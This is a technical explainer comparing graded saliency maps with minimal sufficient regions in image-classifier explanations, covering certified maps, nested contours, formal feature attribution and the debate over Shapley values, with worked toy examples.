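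A direct comparison would need questions that don't favour either explanation. Asking what the model outputs when only the sufficient region is visible would favour the region, because that explanation already contains the answer. Asking which of two patches has a larger effect would favour the heatmap. A fairer test would show people new pairs of partly hidden photographs, as Shitole and colleagues did, with both explanations made for the same network. It would also need to include both photographs with only one sufficient region and photographs with several.

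## Can one explanation show both sufficiency and degree?

One explanation can show both how much each part of an image contributed to the model's prediction and which part is enough to produce it, but combining the two usually weakens one of the claims. Some methods score each part but never test whether any region is sufficient. Others start with tested regions but convert them into scores that can't be used to recover those regions.

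### Cutting a graded map at a threshold

The simplest way to combine the two is to keep the highest-valued patches of a graded map and hide the rest, but this need not give a minimal sufficient region. In the photograph with four patches, classifier 1 needs either C or both A and B, while classifier 2 needs C together with A or B. Their Shapley maps are identical, with C highest and A and B tied, so any cut-off keeps the same patches for both, even though their minimal sufficient regions differ.

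| Patches kept | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C | sufficient and minimal | not sufficient |
| C and A | sufficient, not minimal | sufficient and minimal |
| C, A and B | sufficient, not minimal | sufficient, not minimal |

No row is right for both classifiers. Because A and B tie, lowering a cut-off by value also goes from keeping only C to keeping all three. No cut-off can select classifier 1's other minimal region, {A, B}, because C ranks above both.

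Running the model once on the kept patches shows whether they are sufficient with a given fill. If they are not, a user can keep adding patches in order of value, as ReX does, and then remove any that are unnecessary. The finished picture can show graded colours inside a tested outline. The colours and the outline still measure different things, because a Shapley value averages over many partly hidden photographs and the outline is based on only one.

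### Certified maps

A change to a photograph that is too small to see can rearrange a graded map while the prediction stays the same, and then the cut-off selects different pixels. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, produce maps that provably withstand such changes. Their procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Add random noise to the photograph, compute the map, and mark the top K% of pixels with a 1 and the rest with a 0.
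2. Repeat this 100 times with new noise.
3. Label a pixel important if it would get a 1 in more than 75% of all noisy copies, and unimportant if it would get a 0 in more than 75%. Leave it undecided otherwise.

The 100 copies are only a sample, so the program labels a pixel only when a statistical test supports the label, with 99.9% confidence overall. The labels then stay the same for every change to the photograph smaller than

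$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\tau$ is the required share of copies, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is about 0.10. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph would move each value by about a fifteenth of a step on the usual 256-level scale.

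The proof covers only a pixel's place in the ranking. The procedure never runs the classifier on the important pixels alone, so they may not be sufficient.

A stable map can also be useless. In gradient and guided backpropagation maps of ResNet-18's last layer, a very high share of pixels was certified because the maps showed almost the same grid pattern for every photograph. In mosaics of four photographs, the certified pixels fell on the right photograph about as often as expected by chance. Removing those pixels still made the network's confidence collapse, which Anani and colleagues attribute to the grid-shaped holes. Among the 12 methods tested, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation best balanced stability and accurate location. When integrated gradients was applied to input pixels, almost every pixel stayed undecided.

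Anani and colleagues also overlay the important pixels for several values of K, which gives a coarse graded map with a proof for each level. For a photograph of a fish, relevance propagation marks the eye at K = 5% and the whole fish at K = 50%. Each level is a natural candidate for a sufficiency test.

### Nested regions and sliders

Levels are more informative when each comes with the model's output. Karimzadeh and colleagues fit their extremal contours, which are smooth outlines found by optimisation, to a series of target areas from 10% to 70% of the image. They penalise the difference between each outline's area and its target instead of the area itself. Together, the outlines resemble the contour lines of a hill. A graph beside them shows the class probability for each outline, first with the image blurred outside it and then with the image blurred inside it.

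This display shows how much confidence a small region preserves and how much a larger one would add. It does not guarantee that the region is minimal, because the user fixes the area in advance and nobody checks whether part of the region could be removed.

The hill can also mislead, because the program optimises each outline separately, so a small one may not lie inside a larger one. Suppose a peacock's head gives a confidence of 0.6, either half of its tail gives 0.4, the head with half the tail gives 0.7, and the whole tail gives 0.9. The best region of one patch is then the head, but the best region of two patches is the whole tail, which leaves the head out.

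Regions taken from a single ranking are always nested. For the invented classifiers, the first level is C, and running the model with C shown and then with C hidden distinguishes all three. These two tests show that classifier 1 has another sufficient region, but not that this region consists of A and B.

A slider can show the levels one at a time. In their 2025 study of bird identification, Panigrahi and colleagues replaced a heatmap's colours with a plain mask that grew or shrank as the user moved a slider. They dropped the colours because a mask on top of a heatmap made the bird hard to see. The 24 participants also used sliders that hid or showed other kinds of explanation, such as lists of bird parts. Twelve said this control made the explanations less overwhelming, although participants overall rated the filtered versions as containing more information than the static ones.

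Another control let participants edit the bird. Six menus with two options each gave 64 possible birds, and the prediction and explanation changed with the edits. Twelve participants found this overwhelming, and in 61 of 72 trials people changed one part at a time and reset it before trying another. But six people used the edits to correct a misreading of a static explanation.

Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the static and interactive versions. The explanations were mock-ups, so the study could not have shown whether sliders help people predict what a real model will do. A slider on a real map could also display, at each position, the model's confidence when given only the visible part. The explanation at each position would then be tested on the model, much as structured attention graphs attach a confidence to each partly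 hidden photograph.

### Weights inside a sufficient set

DD-CAM works in the opposite direction. It first finds a set of internal units that preserves the class and then grades them. Khadka and colleagues give unit $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\delta_i}{\sum_{j\in S}\delta_j}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the fall in the class score when unit $i$ is set to zero and the rest of the set $S$ stays active. The weights sum to 1, so they compare the units in the set with one another.

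When the rule is applied to patches, the weights don't reflect whether a patch has a substitute outside the region. In classifier 2's region {A, C}, hiding either patch takes the output from 1 to 0, so each gets 1/2, although A has a substitute outside the region and C has none. Dividing by the total also removes the size of the effect. A region that keeps 90% of the peacock classifier's confidence must contain both the head and the tail. Each again gets 1/2, although hiding either would lower the confidence only from 0.9 to 0.8.

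A unit can even be necessary to the set and have a weight of zero. Suppose the predicted class scores 5 and its rival 4, and one unit adds nothing to the predicted class's score but lowers the rival's by 2. Without that unit, the rival scores 6 and the predicted class changes, so the search keeps the unit. But the original class still scores 5, so $\delta_i = 0$ and the unit does not appear in the heatmap. Weighting each unit by how much its removal reduces the margin between the two classes would avoid this.

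### Counting sufficient regions

A grade can reflect all the sufficient regions instead of one. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, define the value of a pixel or other feature as the share of minimal sufficient regions that contain it:

$$\mathrm{FFA}_i = \frac{\text{number of minimal sufficient regions containing } i}{\text{number of minimal sufficient regions}}$$

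Every counted region has a formal guarantee. A value of 0 means the feature belongs to no minimal sufficient region. A value of 1 means it belongs to all of them, so changing that feature alone can change the output.

Yu and colleagues also define a weighted version, in which a larger region's vote counts for less. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) equates the two versions with two older measures of voting power, the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices. The table gives the values of C, A, B and D, in that order.

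| Score | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0 |
| Formal feature attribution | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Weighted version | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 |

Plain counting distinguishes the two classifiers, and C's value of 1 in classifier 2 correctly shows that the output depends on C. The weighted version doesn't distinguish them, because the region containing only C in classifier 1 counts as much as the two regions C shares in classifier 2.

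Counting does not preserve the regions themselves. In classifier 1, C is sufficient alone and A is not, but both have a value of 1/2. The values would be the same if A were sufficient alone and B and C were sufficient together, so a reader of the map could not tell which patch is sufficient alone.

Counting is also slow. In general, even deciding whether a value exceeds zero can be harder than NP, and the number of regions can be very large. Yu and colleagues use the link between sufficient and necessary regions to find them one by one. Their program picks a set of pixels that overlaps every sufficient region found so far. If changing those pixels can change the output, it records a necessary region. If not, the remaining pixels must contain a new sufficient region, which it extracts. A user can stop the search at any time and count the regions already found.

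They tested this on images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, with models made of small decision trees instead of neural networks. The table gives the difference from the exact values, summed over the 100 pixels and averaged over 15 images per task.

| Task | LIME | SHAP | Counting, 10 seconds | Counting, 2 minutes | Counting, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 or 3 | 11.50 | 10.07 | 5.74 | 4.62 | 2.67 |
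| Digit 1 or 7 | 12.64 | 8.28 | 4.16 | 2.50 | 1.01 |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 17.32 | 17.90 | 5.37 | 3.39 | 1.64 |

A few seconds of counting gave a rough approximation. The comparison cannot show that LIME and SHAP are wrong, because it discards the signs of their attributions and scores them against a definition they were not designed to satisfy.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Counting became an alternative to Shapley values during a dispute about whether Shapley values measure importance at all. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature, meaning one in no minimal sufficient set, can have a nonzero Shapley value, while a relevant feature can have a value of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

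Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and these outputs:

| | Second input 0 | Second input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| First input 1 | 1 | 1 |

Take the case where both inputs are 1. The first input guarantees the output of 1 whatever the second is, so the second is irrelevant. If both values of a hidden input are equally likely, the average output is 3/4 with both inputs hidden, 1 with only the first known and 5/4 with only the second known. The Shapley values are

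$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac34\big) + \tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac54\big) = 0 \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\big) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14$$

The input that determines the output gets an attribution of zero, because revealing it raises the average output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other.

Defenders of Shapley values can answer that the values correctly measure how the average output changes as inputs become known. They can also point out that, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Shapley values are the only additive scores with three desirable properties, one of which is that they sum to the change in output. But this uniqueness holds only after someone has chosen how to assign a value to each set of known inputs, and the three properties do not determine that choice.

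The critics now blame the definition of a set's worth, not the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) advises against existing SHAP scores where rigour is paramount, but keeps Shapley values with a new definition of worth. In a simple version, a set is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. The first input above then gets 1 and the second gets 0. This version would not help with classifiers 1 and 2, whose outputs are already 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for the rest. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) reports that modified SHAP software removes some known flaws with negligible effect on performance.

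It is less clear how often ordinary models have this problem. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) concedes that the early counterexamples might have been hand-picked and that they treated class labels as numbers. The example above avoids the second problem because its outputs are numerical quantities rather than labels, but a model with two inputs is weak evidence about image classifiers. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, the statistician Christoph Molnar reports that SHAP and other methods usually gave a coherent picture of the same model, though he admits that this evidence is anecdotal. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, an independent critique from 2020, argues that dividing a payoff among players does not match what people want from an explanation.

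Counting sufficient regions has also drawn criticism, because formal guarantees cover combinations of pixel values that never occur in real images, which makes the regions large. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring the constraints between features can also produce many redundant regions.

Counting gives every minimal region equal weight, so redundant patches change the values. Suppose that in classifier 1, any of three near-identical patches can serve as B. The minimal regions are then {C} and three versions of {A, B}, so C's value falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and A's rises to 3/4, although C is still sufficient alone. Neighbouring patches of a photograph often resemble each other, so it is hard to accept the claim in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) that counting is an "unbiased" measure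 of influence.

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) object in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* that scores built on sufficiency treat all insufficient sets alike, even if one set rules out far more of the changes that would alter the output. Their scores give a feature credit for each such change it helps to rule out. If every minimal necessary region has equal weight, these scores are also 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0 for both classifiers, so the finer measure again does not show the difference that plain counting shows.

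### Scoring regions on their own

For vision-language models, *AnswerMap* (2026) builds a graded map from tests of isolated regions. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows each band to the model alone, and asks whether the thing in question is in it. The value of a cell is the product of two probabilities of "yes":

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

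This takes 16 queries, compared with 65 for hiding each of the 64 cells in turn. It needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it also works on the proprietary model GPT-6-sol.

Each band's score directly measures what the model detects in that band alone. A cell's value is inferred by multiplying the scores of its row and column, because the model is never run on a cell by itself. Suppose one truck is in row 2 and column 3, another is in row 6 and column 7, and each of those four bands has a probability of 0.9. The cells with the trucks get 0.81, but so do the two empty cells where row 2 meets column 7 and row 6 meets column 3. Thinner bands don't fix this, and they can leave the model too little context to answer. With 40 bands in each direction, the maps agreed much less well with where the model itself pointed than with six.

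To test the maps, the researchers greyed out the eight highest-valued cells and repeated questions that the model had answered correctly. On questions about text in photographs, this changed 53.4% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers, compared with 48.8% when the cells were chosen by hiding one at a time and 8.2% when they were chosen at random. On three other models, the maps changed less than one percentage point more answers than hiding one cell at a time, so their clearer advantage is that they need fewer queries.

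Greying out the cells tests whether the model needs them, not whether they are sufficient. In another test, adding a close-up of the highlighted region raised accuracy from 91.6% to 92.4%, while adding a random close-up lowered it to 89.0%. This doesn't establish sufficiency either, because the model still had the full photograph. Asking the original question with only the highlighted cells visible would test their sufficiency directly and take one more query.
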